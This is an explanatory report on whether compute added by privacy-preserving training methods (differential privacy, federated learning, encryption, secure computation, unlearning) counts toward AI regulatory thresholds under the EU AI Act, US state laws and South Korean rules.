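# Privacy-preserving training methods and compute thresholds in AI regulation

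## What do compute thresholds measure, and which privacy methods are at issue?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that a law uses to select AI models for closer oversight. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots) when training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The figure is a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and so able to do more harm if someone misuses them.

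However, some of the computation used in training does not make a model more capable. Developers who work with sensitive data, such as medical records or private messages, can use methods that protect the people or organisations behind it. Five such methods are differential privacy, federated learning, homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and machine unlearning. They add operations, make the usual ones less productive, or do both. A model trained with them may therefore cross a threshold that an equally capable model trained without them would stay under. Whether the law counts this extra computation, and whether it should, depends first on what the thresholds measure.

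### Training and its arithmetic

A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed pattern of calculations that uses them, called the architecture. Training finds useful values for the parameters by repeating three steps many times. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the network to predict each next token, then measures how far off the predictions were. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower that error. The parameter update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

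A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that the computer stores with a fraction and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Arithmetic on whole numbers is a different kind of operation, which matters for encrypted training. In this report, an amount of FLOP is always a total number of operations, while speed is given in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

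Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and this makes the total easy to estimate. In the forward pass each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running sum: two operations per parameter and token. The backward pass involves two calculations of that same size. One finds how the error depends on the parameter itself; the other finds how it depends on the numbers that came in from the layer before, so that the calculation can continue further back. That makes four more operations. The update happens only once per batch, and its cost is small enough to ignore. Hence:

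training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This architecture-based estimate needs only the model's design and the amount of training data, so a developer can make it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends the formula for most cases and checks it on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which also counts the compute used to relate distant parts of a long text to each other, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

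Now take an invented run of realistic size, the reference run. A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The run ends 10% below the EU threshold. Anything that adds more than 10^24 FLOP, about 11% of the run, takes it over.

A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines instead:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

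Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 4,000 of these chips would complete the reference run in about 65 days.

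The two estimates rarely match exactly. Across 23 models with enough published detail to calculate both, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. For a model as close to the threshold as the reference run, the choice of method alone could determine whether the extra duties apply.

Privacy methods can widen the gap. The factor of six describes ordinary training and has no term for encryption, whereas a hardware-based estimate, as Erben and colleagues note, normally captures everything that ran on the chips. However, developers commonly calculate utilisation by comparing the number of tokens processed per second with the most that the chips could process for that architecture. On that definition, privacy work lowers the utilisation figure, so the hardware-based estimate omits the extra operations too. It includes them only if utilisation covers every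 operation the chips execute. Erben and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows from their definition.

### Why legislators count operations

Before models reach the public, legislators want to identify those that could cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that harm in advance. Training compute serves as a practical substitute, partly because it correlates with capability. Researchers have established "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Particular skills improve less regularly. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, could barely do arithmetic, but the ability jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

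Another merit of compute is that a developer can estimate it when planning a run and knows it well before release, while tests of dangerous abilities need a model to test. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least roughly, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or design. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

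Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute will generally end up with a weaker model. This depends on a direct relation between compute and capability, which they say holds for a *given* architecture and training algorithm. Differential privacy and the other methods that act during training change the training procedure, so there is no reason to expect the same relation to hold for them.

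Even for ordinary training, compute is only a proxy. Heim and Koessler consider it suitable as an initial filter but too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that, for language models, these gains are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Some training methods also improve a model far more per operation than others. Epoch AI, a research group, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same model and received further training in step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. The further training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main training run, though part of the gain came from letting the model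 reason for longer when answering. Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, and tools such as web search can add abilities after training.

In all these cases the operation count understates what the model can do. Privacy methods make the count overstate it, because they add operations without making the model more capable.

The level of the threshold is also disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission can amend the figure. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

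### What crossing the EU threshold entails

Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The duties that follow fall on the provider, the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The provider must:

- notify the Commission, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it;
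- evaluate the model;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- ensure the cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below the threshold, must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the developer of the reference run, the extra 11% of compute would determine whether the systemic-risk obligations also apply.

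The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, at first without fines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special obligations.

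It is less clear how closely anyone will check a provider's compute calculations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. Until it does, a provider's own decision about which operations to count will matter a good deal.

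### The five privacy methods

The methods protect against different people, and developers often combine them.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a training process produces. Developers usually achieve it by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise to the parameter updates. It protects against someone with access to the finished model who tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or what the record contained.

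In federated learning, the data stays with its holders, which may be a few hospitals or millions of phones. Each holder trains a copy of the model and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This avoids the dangers of collecting raw data in one place. The changes can still reveal something about the training data, so federated learning alone is a fairly weak safeguard.

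Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. This protects the data from whoever runs the computer, such as a cloud company that rents out its chips.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without seeing one another's inputs. In a common version, each party splits its data into random-looking shares that reveal nothing on their own and distributes them among the participants. The inputs stay private as long as not too many parties collude.

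Machine unlearning changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, or so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. A provider might use it when a person asks to have their data deleted, or to remove instructions for making a weapon. It protects against people who would otherwise extract that material from the model.

### Separable overhead and efficiency loss

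These methods can raise an operation count in two ways. They can add separable overhead, which is operations that serve only privacy and can be identified and subtracted. They can also cause efficiency loss, where ordinary training operations yield less capability, so reaching the same capability takes more of them.

Suppose a student is preparing for an exam from confidential files. If she spends ten minutes of every session signing the files out of a safe and back in, a timesheet can list those minutes separately from her study time. If instead someone has blacked out parts of the pages, she studies for the whole session but learns less. She may need more sessions to reach the same mark, but the timesheet can't separate the extra time caused by the missing passages from the rest of her study time.

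Invented figures for the reference run illustrate the same contrast. If encryption adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the original 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but a provider with good records can show that the training itself stayed below it. If noise slows learning so that the developer needs 18 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion to reach the same quality, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, also above the threshold. All of these operations belong to normal forward and backward passes, so the records contain no separate overhead to subtract. To argue that the model is really a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, the provider would have to estimate how much training would have sufficed without the noise. The direct way to find out is a second run of nearly the same size on the unprotected data.

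Even separable overhead can be hard to subtract. Erben and colleagues point out that utilisation measurements cover a whole chip and cannot separate the work of processes running at the same time. A provider that wants to deduct privacy operations must therefore count them from the algorithm's design or run them on separate chips. Some methods also have both effects. Differential privacy, for example, requires extra steps to cap each example's influence, which a provider could in principle list, and its noise reduces what the model gains from each token.

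## Which compute counts under the EU AI Act?

Whether a provider may subtract privacy operations from its compute total depends on which operations EU law counts. Two binding provisions bear on this, Article 51(2) of the AI Act and the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, explains what the legislators meant and helps courts interpret the articles, but it cannot override them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are also relevant but do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

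None of the rules on counting compute in these texts mentions differential privacy, federated learning, encrypted computation or unlearning, so the claims below about those methods are inferences from general wording.

### The binding text

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

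"Cumulative" means that compute from the different stages of training is added together. The phrase "used for its training" makes no exception for particular kinds of operations. Read on its own, it would cover adding noise to updates for differential privacy, and probably arithmetic on encrypted data, because a developer does both to train the model. It covers a privacy audit of the finished model less clearly.

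A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still face the extra duties. Article 51(1) also covers models that show high-impact capabilities in suitable tests, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider that deducts privacy operations and arrives at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption, but the Commission could still designate its model. A provider above the threshold can contest the classification but bears the burden of proof, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes.

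The Act measures training compute in floating-point operations, which Article 3(67) defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Taken literally, this definition includes assignments, which store a value (for example, by copying a number to another place in memory), but excludes arithmetic on whole numbers. Neither of the usual estimates counts assignments. The exclusion of whole-number arithmetic could matter a great deal for encrypted training, which relies heavily on it.

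The European Commission's guidelines do not close this gap. The Commission wants providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, but it does not mention integer operations. In its 2024 brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends treating integer and floating-point operations alike. That advice has no legal force, so it cannot widen the definition in Article 3.

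### Purpose, effect and mechanism

The Act's preamble explains what "cumulative" covers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the total includes the computation used across activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release. Examples are pre-training (the long initial stage on general data), fine-tuning (shorter, more specialised training afterwards) and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). Whether a computation counts therefore depends on the developer's reason for running it.

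The wording is ambiguous in two places. The total "includes" such computation, but it could include other computation too. It is also unclear whether the test applies to a whole activity or to each operation within it. Pre-training is an activity intended to enhance capabilities, so on a broad reading everything that happens during pre-training counts, including privacy steps. On a narrow reading, differential privacy is a separate "method" intended to protect people, not to enhance capabilities, so its computation does not count. The phrase "used across the activities" fits the broad reading better but does not rule out the narrow one.

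In the Annex to its guidelines, the Commission quotes the recital and then adds its own rule that providers should generally account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This is an effect test, so the developer's intentions are irrelevant. The Commission then adds a mechanism test, under which providers should include "in particular" any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

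In ordinary training, the three tests nearly always give the same result, because developers update parameters to improve the model and usually succeed. With differential privacy, the tests give different results. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and capping each example's influence and adding noise takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Test | Do the capping and noise count? | Total |
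|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No, if one judges these steps separately: they serve to protect people in the data | 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold |
| Effect | No: the noise generally makes the model less capable | 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold |
| Mechanism | Yes: the noise is part of every change to the parameters | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold |

In a conflict, the articles prevail over the recital, and the recital over the guidelines. That ranking is of limited help here, because Article 51(2) contains none of the three tests and the recital does not clearly exclude anything. To deduct the capping and noise, a provider would have to argue that computation "used for its training" means only computation that makes the model more capable. The best support for this reading is the recital's explanation that the law counts operations because compute approximates capability.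 The plain words of the article and the Commission's instruction to include whatever contributes directly to updates weigh against it. The Court could reject that instruction, but until it does, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider should expect the capping and noise to count.

The structure of the guidelines supports this conclusion. They contain a second, lower threshold, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative criterion is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, combined with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates as training compute. Providers use the broader cumulative total when they assess systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to count update compute for every model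 and to add other contributions for the most compute-intensive ones.

However, a model above the lower threshold may still not count as general-purpose if its abilities are too narrow. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can transcribe speech but do nothing else well. At 10^25 FLOP, a provider that wants to contest the classification has to go through the formal procedure.

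### What the exclusions suggest for privacy work

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers do not have to count. It presents them as examples and notes that the list may change as technology evolves, so a provider can argue that compute used for privacy work should also be excluded. This argument is stronger for some of the listed exclusions than for others.

- **Publicly accessible synthetic data.** Providers may leave out the compute that went into generating it, since nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data. This reason is practical and has nothing to do with capability. It could still help in a particular case. If a hospital publishes artificial patient records that it generated with differential privacy, an AI developer that trains on them need not count the hospital's compute. If the developer generates such records itself and keeps them private, it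 must count the forward passes that produced them.

- **Purely diagnostic processes.** The Commission's examples are evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A privacy audit, where testers attack a model to see whether it reveals its training data, fits this exclusion directly. Capping and noise do not, because they change the training instead of examining its result.

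- **Lessons learnt by humans.** This covers exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. Trial runs to find a suitable amount of noise should qualify, provided that the developer discards the trial models and keeps only the knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum reaches a similar result for discarded versions of a model.

- **Parent models in distillation.** In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another, called the parent. The parent's training stays out of the count although it plainly contributes to the new model's abilities. The exclusion therefore provides no general argument about compute that adds no capability, but it may help a provider whose privacy or unlearning method involves distillation.

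- **Auxiliary models.** These are models that assist in training, such as a reward model that scores answers. A classifier that a developer trains to find and remove personal data from the training text could plausibly qualify. The guidelines do not address the cost of then running the classifier over the text.

The remaining exclusion, recomputation of activations to save memory, is the closest to privacy work. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. Keeping them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time. If the developer of the reference run recomputed all of them, this would amount to one more forward pass, or two extra operations per parameter and token:

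2 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, but the provider could still report 9 × 10^24.

The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had justified it on the grounds that the extra operations serve only to save memory and do not make the resulting model more capable. Similar reasoning would also apply to most privacy overhead, which serves only to protect data. The exclusion also shows that the mechanism test has limits. The backward pass uses the recomputed activations to calculate each update, so on a literal reading the recomputation contributes directly to the update, but the Commission still excludes it.

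Some privacy methods resemble recomputation more than others. Recomputation repeats a calculation and gets the same numbers, so it leaves the trained model unchanged. The additional operations in training on encrypted data resemble this quite closely, because the developer should end up with the same parameters as in ordinary training, apart from small approximation errors. The comparison is weaker for differential privacy, because its noise changes the parameters. It fails for efficiency loss. If a developer trains on three trillion more tokens to compensate for noise, those tokens require new forward and backward passes rather than repeating old ones.

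The Commission excludes recomputation from the compute count, even though it frees memory and so allows a developer to train a larger model on the same chips. Encryption can also have an indirect benefit, because it can give a developer access to records that their owners would otherwise withhold, and those records may improve the model. The exclusion of recomputation suggests that an indirect benefit of this kind is not enough to make the compute for encryption count.

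Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 synthetic samples for its own use and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have made the selection without the other 90. By the same reasoning, a regulator could argue that encrypted operations count where the data owners insisted on encryption, since the training could not have taken place without them. But generating extra samples helps the developer obtain better data, whereas encryption does not change the data's content. The guidelines do not settle whether the two cases should be treated alike.

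### From the April draft to the final guidelines

Three months before the final text, the Commission's AI Office published a working version for comment, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It counted only compute from activities that were part of training or fed directly into it. It excluded early research, small test runs and the search for good training settings, as well as techniques that improve a model's performance only when people use it.

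The draft also kept the recital's purpose test. Providers were to count activities only if they belonged to training or fed into it and were also intended to enhance capabilities. A provider of a model with differential privacy could therefore have accepted that the capping and noise were part of training but argued that they were not intended to enhance capabilities. The final text makes this argument harder because, although it quotes the recital, the Commission's own rule now refers to what contributed to capabilities and to parameter updates, not to intentions.

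In other respects, the final version is more lenient than the draft. The draft's passage on what to count did not exclude recomputation, and it included synthetic data from third parties, for which providers could use reasonable estimates. Providers can argue by analogy with recomputation only under the final text.

The permitted error also changed. In April, the AI Office presumed that approximations were valid if they altered the result by less than 5%. The Frontier Model Forum had recommended the same figure, to let developers ignore minor calculations such as adding bias terms, which are constants inside the network. The final guidelines allow any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

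The 5% rule allowed providers to omit small items knowingly, while the 30% margin covers uncertainty about the whole total, for instance when a provider has to estimate it before training ends. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin permits a true value between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. A moderate privacy overhead that the provider has not measured could therefore go unreported. A provider that has measured the overhead and knows that the total is 1.1 × 10^25 should not be able to rely on the margin, because its estimate must reflect its "best judgement".

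Even a 30% margin may not cover the difference between a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. Erben and colleagues found that the two differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. With a difference of that size, if the provider reports the lower figure, the higher one is 40% above it, outside the margin. If it reports the higher figure, the lower one is about 29% below it, just inside the margin.

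The choice of method can also determine whether the total includes privacy operations. The architecture-based formula omits them, and a hardware-based estimate includes them only if the utilisation figure counts every operation the chips execute. The guidelines accept both methods, and the Annex does not specify which kind of "GPU utilisation" it means. A provider could therefore leave out privacy operations without deciding that the law excludes them. The provider's duty to document its assumptions is the main safeguard against this.

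### The two-question test

The phrase about compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" was not in the draft's passage on what to count. It is central to the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, whose pool of experts advised the Commission on the guidelines. The study is outside advice and not the Commission's position, but it offers something that the guidelines lack, which is a procedure for doubtful cases. The starting point is that compute counts unless there is a clear ground for excluding it. For an ambiguous technique, the provider answers two questions:

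1. Does the computation directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts.

The question about inputs is necessary because some models help produce their own training data. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the result took only about 10^11 FLOP, so counting the updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The search belongs in the total because the resulting positions reflected the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

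Most privacy work during training would count under this test. Differentially private training would count because it caps contributions computed from the model's current state and adds noise that goes into the parameters. Arithmetic on encrypted data counts if it updates the model, even if the updated parameters stay encrypted. Encrypting a dataset before training doesn't count, because it changes no parameters and the developer could do it at any time. The test does not consider capability, and Erben and colleagues warn against exempting techniques because of their aims.

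Applied literally, the test would count recomputed activations because they depend on the model's current state, but the Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude them.

Two other proposals in the study would soften the result. Under one of them, operations that together make up less than 20% of the total would need no detailed tracking unless the authority asked for it. In the earlier example, encryption adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the reference run. This is 18% of the total, so it would fall under this rule.

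Erben and colleagues also want providers to submit both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, with the geometric mean of the two deciding whether the model crosses the threshold. To obtain it, one multiplies the estimates and takes the square root. If the hardware-based figure captures the encryption and the formula does not, the calculation is:

√(1.1 × 10^25 × 9 × 10^24) ≈ 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP

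The model would end up just below the threshold because one of the two estimates leaves out encryption, although nobody had decided to exempt it. The Commission adopted neither proposal. A provider may choose one method, and the guidelines contain no 20% rule.

### The position in December 2026

The threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, substantially revised the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. However, its changes to Article 3 concern safety components and categories of small and medium-sized company, not floating-point operations, and it left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text gives the original figure.

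The Commission could have changed the number separately through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted in the Act. It had not committed to an update when Bertuzzi reported in April, and there is no sign that it has made one since. Neither the timeline that European Parliament Research updated in October nor Uuk's late-November newsletter indicates a new threshold. The guidelines also appear to be unchanged, since the Commission's page for them offered only the July 2025 version in May 2026.

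The Omnibus adds Article 4a, which allows providers of AI models, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must use "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", but the Act's rules on counting compute make no allowance for the compute that these measures may take.

If the Commission wanted to make an allowance for privacy operations, it would be simpler to add them to the exclusions in its guidelines, which it can revise at any time. The Court of Justice could still disagree with that exclusion. A delegated act might not be the right instrument, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators for capability, but does not expressly let it redefine which computation counts toward the total.

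## Do the rules of other jurisdictions count differently?

The main compute thresholds outside the EU are 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. American definitions include arithmetic on whole numbers and apply regardless of a computation's purpose, so they leave less room than EU law for deducting computation used for privacy methods. South Korea counts only floating-point operations, and a model must meet further criteria before any duties apply.

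### The laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in 2026, as the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms. The enacted text, available in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

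New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word and applies from 1 January 2027. The first version also had a cost test, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as more than $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models. Encryption would have pushed a developer closer to both that limit and the compute threshold. The amended Act has a revenue test, which does not depend on how a developer trains.

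Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. The legal publisher Chambers describes the threshold in the draft decree as at least 10^26 floating-point operations of "cumulative computation used for learning". The system must also meet criteria published by the Minister of Science and ICT. The law firm ZwillGen also says that compute is one of several criteria a system must meet, but gives the figure in operations *per second*, which must be a mistake. Developers of covered systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results, according to the law firm Baker Botts's summary of the draft rules.

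The United States has no federal law of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds were interim, and the Commerce Department could replace them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

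It also appears in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 such operations. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses it alongside two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. It is unconfirmed whether the two newer proposals use a compute trigger, or whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July definition.

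| Law or bill | Threshold and status in December 2026 | Operations | Later modifications added? | Purpose test? | Effect of crossing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25; in force | Floating-point | Yes | In a recital | Presumption, which the provider can contest |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26; in force | Integer and floating-point | Yes, expressly | No | Decisive for any foundation model |
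| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26; applies from 1 January 2027 | Integer and floating-point | Yes, expressly | No | Decisive for any foundation model |
| South Korea, draft decree wording | At least 10^26; decree in force | Floating-point | Probably, since the total is "cumulative" | No | Not enough alone; further criteria apply |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26; bill, since revised | Integer and floating-point | Yes, if substantial | None in the sponsor's summary | Decisive for any foundation model |
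| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data; revoked | Integer and floating-point | Not stated | No | Reporting duty |

### Whole-number arithmetic

Whether a rule counts "floating-point" or "integer or floating-point" operations matters most for homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, which rely heavily on whole numbers. It makes little difference to differential privacy, where developers cap contributions and add noise with ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

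The American wording covers integer operations of every kind, though its drafters probably did not have encryption in mind. They may have included integers because developers can run parts of a neural network on low-precision integers to save time and memory, and a threshold limited to floating-point operations would not count that work.

Read literally, the wording covers too many operations. Computers constantly use whole numbers for supporting tasks, such as working out where in memory a value is stored, and neither of the usual compute estimates includes these steps. A developer could reasonably argue that the legislators meant to count only the model's arithmetic. That argument would not help a developer who trains on encrypted data, because there the integer operations are the model's arithmetic, carried out in encrypted form.

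### Fine-tuning and other changes

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the compute for the original training run plus the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for good outputs. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a similar rule for the FRONTIER Act that covers any later "substantial modification".

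A developer therefore cannot exclude privacy overhead from the compute total by confining it to a later training stage. If a company trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on private messages with differential privacy, the compute used to cap gradients and add noise during fine-tuning counts toward the same total as the initial training. Machine unlearning also changes an existing model, but whether that change is a "material" modification is debatable.

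The rules apply differently when another organisation does the fine-tuning. A group of hospitals might take a freely available model, whose developer used 2 × 10^26 operations, and adapt it to patient records using another 10^22. The adapted model seems to meet the definition of a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". The hospitals used only 10^22 operations themselves, so on the more natural reading they are not frontier developers. In New York, "person" includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert, which could matter when several organisations train a model together.

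The words "intends to use" also mean that a developer who has started a run and plans to exceed 10^26 operations is already covered. If encryption accounts for the excess, the developer needs to decide before training begins whether to count the encryption operations.

### No purpose test and no list of exclusions

Under EU law, the best argument for deducting privacy operations comes from the recital about activities "intended to enhance" capabilities. Neither state law has a comparable phrase. A developer in California could still argue that a model is "trained using" only the operations that teach it something, and that encryption or noise protects people instead. This argument is weak for deducting differential privacy operations, because capping and adding noise are steps in the training algorithm. It is somewhat stronger for encryption, which leaves the learning procedure largely unchanged,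 but the statute refers to a quantity of computing power and does not distinguish between the purposes it serves.

California and New York also have no counterpart in their statutes to the European Commission's list of excluded compute. This has consequences even for ordinary training. Take a run ten times the size of the reference run, with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

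If the developer recomputes all activations to save memory, the chips perform another 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU total remains 9 × 10^25, because the Commission excludes recomputation. On a literal reading of SB 53, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. A developer in California therefore has no accepted exclusion for recomputation to cite when arguing that encryption should be excluded too.

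The American wording may be narrower than the EU's on synthetic data. The EU requires developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that they keep private. SB 53 mentions only the training run and later modifications. The total "shall include" these items, so the list is not exhaustive, but generating data beforehand is not obviously part of training.

Neither state law prescribes how to estimate compute, so whether the total includes privacy operations can depend on the method chosen, as in the EU.

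### Do any of the texts name privacy methods?

The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention any of the five methods, and neither does the compute criterion in South Korea's draft decree. There also appears to be no official guidance on how to count them under these laws.

Executive Order 14110 defined "privacy-enhancing technology" with examples that included secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, federated learning and differential privacy, and it told federal agencies to support research on such tools and encourage their use. Yet its compute threshold for reporting made no allowance for them. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a government can want developers to use these methods and still count the operations they require. The privacy provisions and the reporting threshold were in separate parts of a very long order, and nothing in its text suggests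 that the drafters considered how one would affect the other.

State officials could still address the question. New York's law authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt implementing rules, which might include rules on counting compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

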